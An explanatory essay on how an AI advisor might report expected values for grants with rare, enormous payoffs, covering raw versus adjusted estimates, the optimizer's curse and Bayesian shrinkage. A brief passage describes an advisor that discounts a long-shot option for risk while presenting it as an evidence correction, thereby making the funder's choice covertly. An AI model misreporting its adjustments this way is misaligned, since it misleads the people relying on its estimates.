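# How AI advisors should report expected value estimates for interventions with rare, very large payoffs

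## The decision, the advisor and three ways to report

Some grants and public policies, such as funding for research that might prevent a catastrophic pandemic, will most likely achieve nothing but have a small chance of an enormous benefit. An *extreme-tail intervention* is an action like this, whose expected benefit comes almost entirely from a very unlikely and very large payoff. To compare one with an ordinary project, funders commonly reduce both to an *expected value*, the average of all possible results weighted by their probabilities. An AI system that advises a funder can report this number as calculated, adjust it toward what similar projects usually achieve, or give the whole range of possible results with their probabilities. The choice makes little difference for a well-understood project, but it can reverse the recommendation for an extreme-tail intervention.

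Funders already use AI for part of this work. Coefficient Giving, a large US philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, assesses many grants with back-of-the-envelope calculations, which are rough models that compare a grant's expected benefit with its cost. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes a web app in which an AI model drafts such a calculation from a grant idea. Webster, who leads the funder's adoption of AI, calls the output imperfect and expects a grant investigator to review it. The charity evaluator GiveWell found AI's quantitative estimates unreliable in an earlier trial of AI critiques, described in *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), but by August 2026 it had trained an AI model to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness models under human oversight. An investigator reviewing an AI-drafted calculation needs to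 know what kind of number it contains.

### Two ways to spend $10 million

A hypothetical funder has $10 million and two options. Option A is a well-measured health programme that saves 2,000 lives. Option B is a project that, by the advisor's estimate, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing 100 million deaths and otherwise does nothing.

The expected value of A is simply 2,000 lives, since the result is close to certain. For B, the advisor multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the products:

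(1/10,000 × 100,000,000) + (9,999/10,000 × 0) = 10,000 lives.

Option A therefore costs $5,000 per life saved, and option B costs $1,000 per life saved in expectation. The 10,000 is B's *raw expected value*, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its estimated probability, with no correction for error in the estimates.

Real grant analysis uses the same arithmetic. Hickman's *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (2025) gives a formula for Coefficient Giving's grants: multiply the benefits per year by the years of benefit and the chance of success, then divide by the cost. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) works through a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an added treatment for tuberculosis. The staff estimated that the drug, if it worked, would prevent about 19,900 deaths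 a year, a benefit they valued at $54 billion in the funder's own unit. They expected the grant to bring that benefit forward by one year, gave the later trials a 40 percent chance of success and estimated the whole programme's cost at $7 million. This gave a return of roughly 3,000 times the money spent, above the funder's bar of about 2,000.

Option B differs from the tuberculosis grant mainly in its chance of success, but the difference is large enough to change what an expected value means in practice. One can read an expected value as the average result over many independent repetitions. A funder that makes dozens of independent grants, each with a 40 percent chance of success, will see many succeed, and its average result will be near the expected value. A funder that backed 10,000 independent projects like B would still face a 37 percent chance that every one failed.

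The *mean* of a distribution is its expected value, and the *median* is the value that has half the probability on either side. For A, both are about 2,000 lives. For B, the mean is 10,000 and the median is zero. No funder of B will observe 10,000 lives saved, because the project saves either nobody or 100 million people.

A gap of this kind is typical of a distribution with a *heavy tail*, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Deaths from pandemics follow such a distribution. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year and found an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory epidemics and pandemics. But in about four out of five simulated years, no outbreak began that killed more than about 530 people, so a planner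 who looked only at the typical year would miss nearly all of the expected deaths. About half of the simulated outbreaks were tiny, with 120 deaths on average, while the 1.4 percent that killed more than 50 million people accounted for 68 percent of all deaths.

The same simulations give a 5.8 percent chance that a respiratory pandemic with at least 100 million deaths begins within ten years, so the stake in option B is plausible. If B were a pandemic project, an advisor might arrive at its odds by multiplying that 5.8 percent by the project's chance of stopping such a pandemic if one came. A 1 in 580 chance would give 1 in 10,000. The 5.8 percent rests on an elaborate epidemiological model, but the 1 in 580 would be close to a guess.

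### Uncertain results and uncertain estimates

Option B involves two kinds of uncertainty. The *outcome distribution* gives the probability of each possible result, here a 99.99 percent chance of saving nobody and a 0.01 percent chance of saving 100 million people. The *estimate distribution* is the advisor's uncertainty about the expected value itself. The true chance of success might be 1 in 100, which would make the expected value a million lives saved, or 1 in 10 million, which would make it ten. Option A has little uncertainty of either kind.

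Health economists make the same distinction in different terms. *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Analysis*, a report by a joint task force of two professional societies, separates stochastic or "first-order" uncertainty, which is about what happens, from parameter or "second-order" uncertainty, which is about the model's inputs. It also identifies structural uncertainty, which is about the model itself.

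The tuberculosis grant shows how much an estimate can change as staff learn more about a field, even before any trial has succeeded or failed. A little over a year after making the grant, Open Philanthropy staff thought they should have put the chance of success closer to 30 percent than 40, and the speed-up closer to three years than one. They had also come to think that widespread adoption might take 18 years, while the original model covered only the eight years to the end of the trials.

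Structural doubts weigh most heavily when the stated probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of an event has really calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. With X for the event and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

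Their example is a safety analysis that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening when it is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

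For option B, the correction will more often lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues discuss arguments that something will not happen, so a flaw in one makes the event more likely. The case for B is an argument that a project could work, and if that argument is flawed, the project probably won't work. With a one in four chance that the argument is flawed, and no chance of success if it is, the estimate falls from 10,000 expected lives to 7,500.

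A funder who cares only about the expected number of lives needs only the average of the advisor's distribution over the odds. Suppose the advisor gives a 50 percent weight to odds of 1 in 10,000, a 49.5 percent weight to 1 in 10 million and a 0.5 percent weight to 1 in 100. The average is again almost exactly 1 in 10,000 and the expected value is again about 10,000 lives. But the estimate now has a heavy tail of its own, because half of that value comes from the hypothesis that the odds are 1 in 100, to which the advisor gives only a 0.5 percent weight.

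The distinction still matters to such a funder, because research can narrow an estimate distribution before the money is spent, whereas the outcome remains a matter of chance until the project has run. If a study could establish which of the three odds is right, the funder would switch to A whenever B turned out to be worth only ten lives. That would add about 985 expected lives, before accounting for the cost of the study.

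### What similar projects usually achieve

The raw calculation treats A's 2,000 and B's 10,000 as equally reliable, although one rests on measurement and the other on a chain of judgments. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) objects to this. It compares a restaurant with three reviews that average five stars to one with 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, but ranking by average score puts the first on top.

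The remedy is to start from a *prior*, which is what one believes about the value of such projects before seeing the estimate for this one. Combining the prior with the estimate produces a *posterior*, whose mean is the *adjusted estimate*. *Shrinkage* is how far a noisy estimate moves toward the prior as a result, and noisier estimates move further.

GiveWell takes its simplest illustration from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. At the time, the site in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site-wide average of 3.66 out of 5. For a beer with *v* real reviews that average *R*, the score was

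*v*/(*v* + 10) × *R* + 10/(*v* + 10) × 3.66.

A single five-star review lifts a beer only to 3.78. A hundred of them lift it to 4.88.

The number ten was a judgment call, and GiveWell could find no formal justification for it. When the site had earlier weakened its prior, its rankings changed dramatically, and little-known beers overtook mainstream ones. But the site had the average score of a beer to use as a starting point. For a deworming charity, GiveWell asks whether the right comparison is the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charitable dollar, and notes that nobody has those averages. A prior for Option B is even harder to set, because the natural comparison is with other projects that aimed to avert disasters, and nearly all of them would show no visible result even if some had been well worth funding.

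This difficulty makes an adjusted figure hard to interpret unless the advisor also discloses the prior behind it. But the raw figure is not a neutral default, because an advisor that leaves out the prior trusts a rough guess about B as much as a measurement of A, which is a strong assumption.

### Three reports on option B

In a *raw report*, the advisor states that B saves 10,000 lives in expectation, five times as many as A.

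In an *adjusted report*, the advisor gives the figure after shrinkage. That figure lies between 10,000 and the value the advisor's prior implies for projects like B, and it may well be below A's 2,000.

In a *full-distribution report*, the advisor says that B has a 99.99 percent chance of saving nobody and a 0.01 percent chance of saving 100 million people. It adds that the true odds of success could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100.

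Current practice leans toward single numbers. Open Philanthropy staff often rerun a calculation with optimistic and pessimistic inputs, but rarely model full distributions. Hickman explains that they eventually choose one best-guess figure for every large grant, however many versions they build, so that they can track their impact and compare programme areas.

*Introducing Squiggle AI* presents a tool that can produce these distributions by having a language model write a probabilistic cost-effectiveness model, usually within three minutes and for well under a dollar. The original version ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now far out of date, and the tool's makers warned that its outputs were often highly overconfident and that separate runs often reached very different results. A range that is too narrow can mislead as badly as a single number. When a user asked about the European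 rule that keeps bottle caps attached to bottles, the models the tool generated put the health benefit at between 30 and 3,000 years of healthy life. One of the tool's makers thought that range was wildly overconfident if it was supposed to cover harm to sea life.

The three reports differ in whether the number is accurate, who applies the prior, who decides how to weigh risk, and what the reader does with the answer.

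Hickman reports a review that checked about 1,000 predictions by the funder's staff. Events they had given around a 40 percent chance happened about 35 percent of the time. Nobody can check odds of 1 in 10,000 this way, because it would take tens of thousands of similar projects. Choosing between options adds another problem, called the *optimizer's curse*. The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when no single estimate is biased.

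Either the advisor or the reader can apply the prior, but each needs to know what the other has done. Otherwise they may discount B twice for the same reason, or not at all. Human analysts already face a mild form of this problem. In 2022 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell analysed samples of each other's grants and found that GiveWell made more explicit downward adjustments to the evidence but also counted more secondary benefits, such as higher incomes. Coefficient Giving knew how both organisations built their numbers, so it was able to settle on a "fudge factor" of 1.18 for comparing the two sets of grants. A reader who receives an estimate of "10,000 lives" from an AI system cannot make a similar conversion without knowing whether the figure is raw or adjusted.

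Attitude to risk is separate from doubt about the evidence. A funder might fully accept the 1 in 10,000 estimate and still prefer almost certainly saving 2,000 lives to a 99.99 percent chance of saving nobody. This is a value judgment that better data on B would not settle. If an advisor lowers B's figure to penalize long odds but presents the change as a correction for weak evidence, it makes the funder's choice without telling the funder.

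How the reader will use the estimate may matter as much as any of this. Open Philanthropy staff weigh these calculations alongside factors such as a grantee's leadership and track record. An investigator in that position can examine a distribution and ask where its tail comes from. A funder that checks each grant against a bar has to turn the distribution back into one number first, so an advisor who reports only the distribution leaves the choice of method to whoever does that conversion.

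## Raw expected values and the optimizer's curse

The main merit of the raw report on option B is that a reader can separate the estimate into its probability and its payoff. The 10,000 lives are a 1 in 10,000 chance multiplied by 100 million lives. A funder who thinks the odds are 1 in 100,000 can calculate that B would save 1,000 lives in expectation, half as many as A. The funder can also calculate that the two options tie at odds of 1 in 50,000, and ask a specialist whether the project's odds are better than that. An adjusted figure of, say, 1,500 lives doesn't give the funder enough information on its own to do either calculation.

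Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and a prominent critic of taking expected values literally, grants part of this case. In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, he says that reasoning from a single explicit model makes assumptions transparent and allows "extreme factors to carry extreme weight", so it can reach surprising conclusions. An advisor that pulled every unusual estimate back toward the ordinary would seldom tell a funder anything new.

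Reporting the raw number also lets funders apply their own knowledge, such as familiarity with the team behind B or a view on how often such projects succeed, to a figure that nobody else has discounted. A raw estimate can also be *unbiased*, which means that for a project of any given true value, overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. Shrinkage gives up this property and tends to underrate exceptional projects, which are the ones a funder of long shots is looking for.

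An unbiased estimate is right on average only for a project that the funder picked without looking at the estimates, but funders usually choose the project with the highest estimate.

### Why the winner disappoints

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem in their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their main examples and gives a short proof.

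Suppose an advisor compares several options. Smith and Winkler define the true value μ(*i*) of option *i* as the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. For option B, this is the expected value at the correct odds, not the number of lives the project eventually saves, which is either zero or 100 million. The advisor's estimate V(*i*) is unbiased, meaning that its average is μ(*i*).

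Let *w* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is truly best. Then V(*w*) is at least as large as V(*b*), because *w* has the highest estimate, and μ(*w*) is no larger than μ(*b*), because *b* is the best. It follows that

V(*w*) − μ(*w*) ≥ V(*b*) − μ(*b*).

The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for *b*. It averages zero because the estimates don't affect which option is truly best. The left-hand side is the amount by which the advisor overestimates the winner. It is never less than the right-hand side, so it averages zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever errors can lift some other option above the best one. For the proof to hold, the errors need not follow a bell curve, be equally large for every option or be independent of each other.

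Smith and Winkler call this average overestimate the expected disappointment. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three draws averages 0.85, so the funder should expect a disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations. If three projects would each save 2,000 lives, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 1,000, the highest estimate would average 2,850.

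The disappointment grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler give figures for up to ten. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, provide a formula that works for larger pools. The highest of *n* standard normal draws averages about

(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

| Number of equally good projects | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations | Average winning estimate if each project saves 2,000 lives and the standard deviation is 1,000 |
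|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2,850 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3,540 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4,040 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5,240 |

The curse is worst when all the options have the same true value, because then there is no best option to find. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with evenly spaced true values. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a faulty simulation, which suggested that the curse fades quickly. The error did not affect their figures for the chance of choosing the best option, which is 73 percent at the smaller gap and 92 percent at the larger. An advisor can therefore pick the best project about nine times out of ten and still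 overstate the value of its picks by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

Shared errors weaken the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the funder will then choose an overestimated option. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen option's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and the bias disappears. If an AI advisor used the same probability of a pandemic for every pandemic project, its errors would be partly shared, which would help keep the ranking of those projects accurate. But if that probability were too high, every pandemic project would look too good compared with option A.

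### When the most speculative option wins

An inflated estimate does not by itself lead to a worse choice. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* demonstrates this with a simulated charity evaluator that ranks 30 projects by lives saved per million dollars. The projects' true effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 50.

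Over 10,000 runs, the estimate for the top-ranked project was typically about 50 lives, or around 25 percent, too high. But that project was truly the best of the 30 in a narrow majority of runs, and in most of the others it was among the best three. Based on these estimates, it was still the best choice for a funder who wanted to save as many lives as possible. When all the estimates are equally noisy, the same discount applies to each, so their order doesn't change.

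The results were very different when some estimates were noisier than others. titotal made 15 of the projects "speculative" by giving their estimates an error of 200 lives, four times the error of the 15 "grounded" projects. The speculative projects were no better on average, but one of them ranked first in 93 percent of the runs. Following the raw ranking meant choosing the worse of the top speculative and top grounded projects about 70 percent of the time. A funder that chose the grounded project with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as a funder that followed the raw ranking.

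This happens because a noisy estimate is more likely to be far too high. Noisy estimates are just as often far too low, but those projects rank low and nobody funds them, so the errors do not cancel out among the projects chosen. When titotal discounted each estimate according to its noise, a grounded project came first 90 percent of the time, and the choice was right in 75 percent of runs. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* points out that Denrell and Liu described the general pattern in 2012. If the reliability of the estimates varies enough, choosing the highest one can predictably select the wrong option.

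The estimates for options A and B are an extreme case of unequal noise. A's estimate can hardly be far off, while B's true expected value might be ten lives or a million. If we were comparing many projects like B, the noise would be roughly equal and ranking them by raw expected value might be tolerable. But when we compare B with A, only B can rank first because of a large error in its favour.

The simulation depends heavily on the assumption that speculative projects vary no more in true value than grounded ones. titotal acknowledges this and explains that the right discount depends on the size of the errors relative to the spread of true values. If one class of projects had errors twice as large as another's and true values twice as widely spread, both would deserve the same discount. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* argues that causes differ so much in expected impact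 that the curse is a minor problem.

This is a serious objection for extreme-tail interventions, since a project that might prevent 100 million deaths could truly be worth thousands of times as much as another. But a funder cannot infer a wide spread of true values from a wide spread of estimates, because errors also widen the spread of estimates. In titotal's speculative group, the standard deviation is about 224 lives for the estimates but only 100 for the true values, so someone who saw only the estimates would think the projects varied more than twice as much as they do.

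### Screening thousands of ideas

AI can make the pool of options far larger. A human team might work through a few dozen ideas, but at Squiggle AI's price, a funder could screen 10,000 ideas for less than $10,000.

Screening more ideas is valuable because a larger pool usually contains better projects. In titotal's model with only grounded projects, increasing the pool from 30 projects to 1,000 would raise the winner's true value from about 183 lives per million dollars to about 290. The average overestimate would also rise, from about 46 lives to about 72.

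The larger pool is more harmful when it mixes grounded and speculative projects. With 1,000 of each, the highest speculative estimate would average about 725 lives and the highest grounded estimate about 362, so a speculative project would rank first almost every time. The true value would average about 145 lives for the top speculative project and 290 for the top grounded one. The speculative project would still be worth half as much as the grounded one, as with 15 projects of each kind, but the gap would have grown from about 78 lives to 145.

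These calculations assume normally distributed errors, which understates the problem for long shots. The expected value of a project like B is usually a product of several guesses, and errors in a product multiply. Suppose the estimates for a group of equally good projects are right on average but follow a lognormal distribution, with about two-thirds within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The highest of ten estimates would then be about 2.7 times the true value in the median case, and the highest of 1,000 would be about 15 times the true value. An advisor who puts B's odds anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million is much more uncertain than this example assumes.

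The same bias can appear within a single project. If an advisor runs a calculation ten times, gets different results and keeps the most favourable one, each run acts as another option in the pool.

Experiments with AI systems that generate and score options show how large the effect can be. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics problems. ("Winner's curse" is an older name for the same kind of bias. It comes from auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the value of the prize.) In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test questions. Most rewrites after the first round made the instructions worse.

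When the test set had only 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 questions that played no part in the selection. With 256 test questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The main experiments used 2024 models, but the overstatement also appeared when a newer model refined an instruction that was already competent. Hu and Tang removed the average bias in the reported improvement by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

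Nobody can check option B this way, because there are no fresh trials of it. The nearest substitute is a new estimate from an analyst who had no part in the selection and does not know which project won. This second estimate helps only to the extent that the new analyst does not share the first one's mistakes, and two copies of the same AI model probably share many.

AI systems can also fail at the more basic task of finding the best option in a long list. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model, gpt-5.6-luna, had to recommend the cheapest home from a list of homes that all met the renter's requirements. It succeeded 93.7 percent of the time with 10 listings, but only 53.5 percent of the time with much longer lists. Sorting code would fix that failure but not the optimizer's curse, which comes from errors in the estimates.

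### Accurate models and false promises

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that even a very accurate model can still be subject to the curse. The paper studies cases in which analysts fit a model to past data, use it to choose the best policy, and then use a model to predict how much good that policy will do. It examines 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported benefits from data-driven decisions. In 53 of them, the reported benefit came from a model's own predictions, and 35 of these used the same model to choose and evaluate the policy. The most common defence of this practice was that the model was accurate.

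One of their theoretical examples shows the flaw in this defence. In it, a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose up to 99 percent of the maximum, then falls to zero at the maximum. An analyst with data on every dose fits a straight line, which is very accurate overall because it is badly wrong only for the last 1 percent of doses. But an analyst who uses the line to pick the best dose will choose the maximum, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 percent of the peak and the true benefit is zero.

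Many analysts try to prevent such errors by *sample splitting*, using one part of the data to choose a policy and another to evaluate it. This works when the errors come from random noise, since the noise differs between the two parts. It fails here because both parts produce the same line, with the same error in the same place. More flexible machine-learning models can fail for a related reason, which is that the methods that stop them from fitting noise also bias their predictions where data are scarce.

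Bastani and colleagues then tested the problem at a realistic scale by simulating the assignment of refugees to 43 places in the United States. Earlier researchers had claimed that using algorithms to match refugees to suitable cities could raise their employment by 22 to 75 percent. Bastani and colleagues designed their simulation so that no assignment method could do better than chance, but the standard evaluation methods still showed gains of about 60 percent. This does not prove that the original claims were false. After seeing the critique, one of the earlier teams produced new estimates that do not rely on predicted outcomes, and these supported a real gain.

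Interventions with rare, very large payoffs are especially prone to this kind of error, because nearly all of their value comes from events with little data. A pandemic model could describe every ordinary outbreak well and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about a project's effect on the largest ones. If an AI advisor used that model to rank thousands of projects, the ones it overestimated most would rise to the top. Running the model again would reproduce the error, so agreement between the two runs would not be evidence that the estimate was right.

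### Does only the ranking matter?

A defender of raw reports can accept much of this and still argue that a funder needs a good choice more than an accurate forecast. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He says the problem is that a naive estimate of the value of the optimizer's decisions is too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad.

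*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) formalizes this distinction for experiments that compare two treatments by defining three quantities. The *selective* winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's true value. The *global* winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. *Regret* is what the decision-maker loses by not choosing the best option. Suppose a funder chooses a project with an estimated value of 3,000 lives and a true value of 1,500, when another project would have saved 2,000. The selective curse is 1,500 lives, the global curse is 1,000 and the regret is 500. Regret always equals the selective curse minus the global one.

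Regret depends only on which option the funder chooses, so a correction that changes the estimates but not their order cannot reduce regret. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the best correction depended on the decision-maker's aim and on how much the treatments differed.

| Aim | Treatments equally good | Small or moderate difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better treatment | Method makes no difference | No correction | No correction |
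| Predict the chosen treatment's result without bias | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Estimate the best treatment's value without bias | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |

*Cross-fitting* is a form of sample splitting. The analyst chooses a winner with one half of the data, estimates its value with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The *bootstrap* estimates the bias by repeating the selection on many random resamples of the data. Sample splitting removed the bias but led to worse choices, because each selection used only half of the data. When Berman and colleagues based their simulation on records from a commercial testing platform, shrinkage predicted the winner's value with the smallest average squared error, but uncorrected averages were still the best guide to which treatment to choose.

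These results support the case for raw reports, but only under favourable conditions. In the main simulations, both treatments had the same number of participants and the same amount of noise, so neither could come out ahead merely because its estimate was less reliable. The analysts also had data they could split or resample, while an advisor assessing option B has no such data.

Even when the ranking is right, many decisions depend on the size of the estimate. Berman and colleagues note that decision-makers need an accurate figure to justify going ahead and to set expectations. If the best grant in a batch had an estimated return of 2,400 times the money spent, and this was 25 percent too high, its true return would be 1,920. That is below Open Philanthropy's bar of about 2,000, so the grant should not be funded even though it ranks first.

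The same problem affects whole budgets. In 2007, Gelman and two co-authors studied a planner who makes many separate choices between two options, picks the better-looking one each time and averages the expected payoffs. That average is too high. A foundation that adds up the raw estimates of its chosen grants makes the same mistake. It can't count on the errors to cancel, because overestimated grants are more likely to be chosen. It might then spend too much now instead of saving the money for better opportunities. In the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you*, someone at Coefficient Giving writes that the curse is an issue there too, and sees it as one reason to divide money among several worldviews, or sets of basic assumptions about what does the most good.

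Trust also depends on the level of the estimates. If the health programmes an advisor ranks highest keep saving fewer lives than it predicted, the funder will start to discount its estimates, probably without knowing how large the discount should be. Projects like B offer no such feedback, so an advisor could overstate their value by a factor of ten for decades before anyone could tell from the results.

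The funder knows that A saves about 2,000 lives, so B should rank first only if its true expected value is higher than that. If B's raw estimate of 10,000 is more than five times the true value, A is the better choice. The funder can't judge from the raw report how likely that is.

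## Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

To judge whether option B's estimate of 10,000 lives is more than five times too high, the funder needs to know how much the true value of such projects varies and how large the errors in such estimates usually are. Shrinkage combines these two quantities with the original estimate to produce an adjusted one. The arithmetic is simple, but when the payoff is rare and very large, the adjusted estimate depends mostly on inputs nobody has measured.

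### The formula for normal distributions

Suppose the true values of comparable projects follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance τ². The advisor's estimate *x* equals a project's true value μ plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σ².

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each possible μ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting the estimate *x* if μ were the true value:

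exp(−(μ − *m*)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(*x* − μ)² / 2σ²).

Multiplying two normal curves produces another normal curve, whose mean lies at its peak. Setting the slope to zero gives

(μ − *m*) / τ² = (*x* − μ) / σ²,

and solving for μ gives the adjusted estimate:

*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight *w* on the estimate is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. The weight is one half if the errors have the same standard deviation as the real differences between projects, and one fifth if their standard deviation is twice as large.

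These weights explain the results of titotal's simulation. The grounded projects had errors half as large as the spread of true values, so their weight is 0.8. The speculative projects had errors twice as large as that spread, so their weight is 0.2. With 1,000 projects of each kind, the top speculative estimate shrinks from 725 lives to 145, and the top grounded estimate shrinks from 362 to 290. These match the average true values of the two top-ranked projects.

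BeerAdvocate's scoring rule is a special case of the formula. It adds ten imaginary reviews with the average score to each beer, which amounts to assuming that the variance in true quality between beers is one tenth of the variance between reviews of the same beer.

Smith and Winkler, quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, recommend this adjustment to correct the optimizer's curse. The adjustment works because the adjusted figure already takes the estimate into account. If the prior and the error size are right, projects with an adjusted estimate of 1,500 lives have an average true value of 1,500, even when the funder picks the project with the highest figure. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, makes the same point about product changes that the company launches only if they pass a test. Selecting on the test result adds no bias on average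 if the company's prior beliefs are correct. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article warns that an adjustment based on poor priors might at worst hide old mistakes.

### Option B in orders of magnitude

To handle option B, the formula needs to use the logarithms of the values. The value of projects like B may vary by factors of ten or a hundred, and the errors in their estimates multiply. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, which makes the normal model more plausible. On a base-10 log scale, 200 lives is 2.3, 10,000 lives is 4, and a difference of 1 is a factor of ten.

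Suppose the funder thinks the median project of B's type and price is worth 200 lives. Suppose also the error in B's estimate has a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth. The remaining input is the spread of the prior.

With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the weight on the estimate is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The posterior median is 2.3 + 0.2 × (4 − 2.3) = 2.64 on the log scale, or about 437 lives. A funder who wants to save as many lives as possible needs the mean, which is higher because the distribution in lives has a long upper tail. If *v* is the posterior variance on the log scale, the mean is the median times 10 to the power 1.15*v*. Here *v* is 0.2, so the adjusted estimate is about 743 lives, and option A is easily the better choice.

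With a prior standard deviation of 1, the weight rises to 0.5. The posterior median is then about 1,414 lives and the mean about 5,323, so B has the higher expected value.

| Prior standard deviation (factors of ten) | Weight on the estimate | Mean before seeing the estimate | Posterior median | Adjusted estimate | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 236 | 252 | 294 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 388 | 437 | 743 | A |
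| 0.75 | 0.36 | 888 | 818 | 2,124 | B, narrowly |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2,834 | 1,414 | 5,323 | B |

The choice changes at a standard deviation of about 0.74. Two funders can therefore agree about the median project, the estimate and its likely error but still disagree about B if one thinks such projects typically vary by a factor of three and the other thinks they vary by a factor of ten.

The widest prior in the table has a mean of about 2,834 lives before the funder sees any estimate for B, which is already more than A's 2,000. A funder with this prior would choose a random project of B's type over the health programme even without B's analysis, because the rare, extremely successful projects raise the average so much. Making the estimate for B much noisier, with an error standard deviation of 2, would lower the adjusted figure only to about 3,650, still above A's 2,000.

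The commenter David Barry found the same sensitivity in 2011 in a real dispute over an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, could save a life for about $100. Responding to GiveWell, Barry supposed that this figure described a charity in the top 5 percent and calculated what the typical charity would spend to save a life. The answer was about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent of charities spanned four orders of magnitude, which is how Barry read GiveWell's view. It was about $260 if they spanned only one, which Barry took to be the view of the rival group Giving What We Can. Barry later noticed that this calculation left out the adjustment to the $100 estimate itself.

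Another commenter, Guy Srinivasan, noticed that "unbiased" is ambiguous when an estimate's errors multiply. The table assumes that B's estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Under the usual definition, an unbiased estimate would instead match the true number of lives on average. With errors this large, the typical estimate would then have to be about 14 times too low to offset rare, enormous overestimates. On that assumption, B's adjusted estimate would be about 1,260 lives with a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and about 20,000, twice the raw figure, with a standard deviation of 1. Few analysts of speculative projects are likely to err on the low side like this, but an advisor that calls its estimate unbiased should say which definition it means.

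### Why the tails decide

When both distributions are normal, the formula removes the same share of the gap between the estimate and the prior mean, however large the gap is. Other distributions behave very differently when an estimate is extreme.

An extreme estimate can come from an exceptional project or an unusually large error. If errors follow a normal curve and the true values of projects have a heavier tail, a huge estimate probably reflects a huge true value. It probably reflects a mistake if the errors have the heavier tail. Suppose the prior is centred on zero, the prior and the errors both have a scale of 1, and the estimate is 10. If both distributions are normal, the adjusted estimate is 5. It rises to about 9.6 if the prior is instead a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, and falls to about 0.4 if the errors have that distribution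 and the prior is normal.

*Bayesian robustness modelling of scale and location parameters using regularly varying distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces work on this behaviour to papers by Dawid in 1973 and O'Hagan in 1979, which set out conditions under which either the data or the prior is rejected in favour of the other. When both tails are equally heavy, the posterior can have one peak near the prior and another near the estimate, and its mean then falls between them, at an unlikely value.

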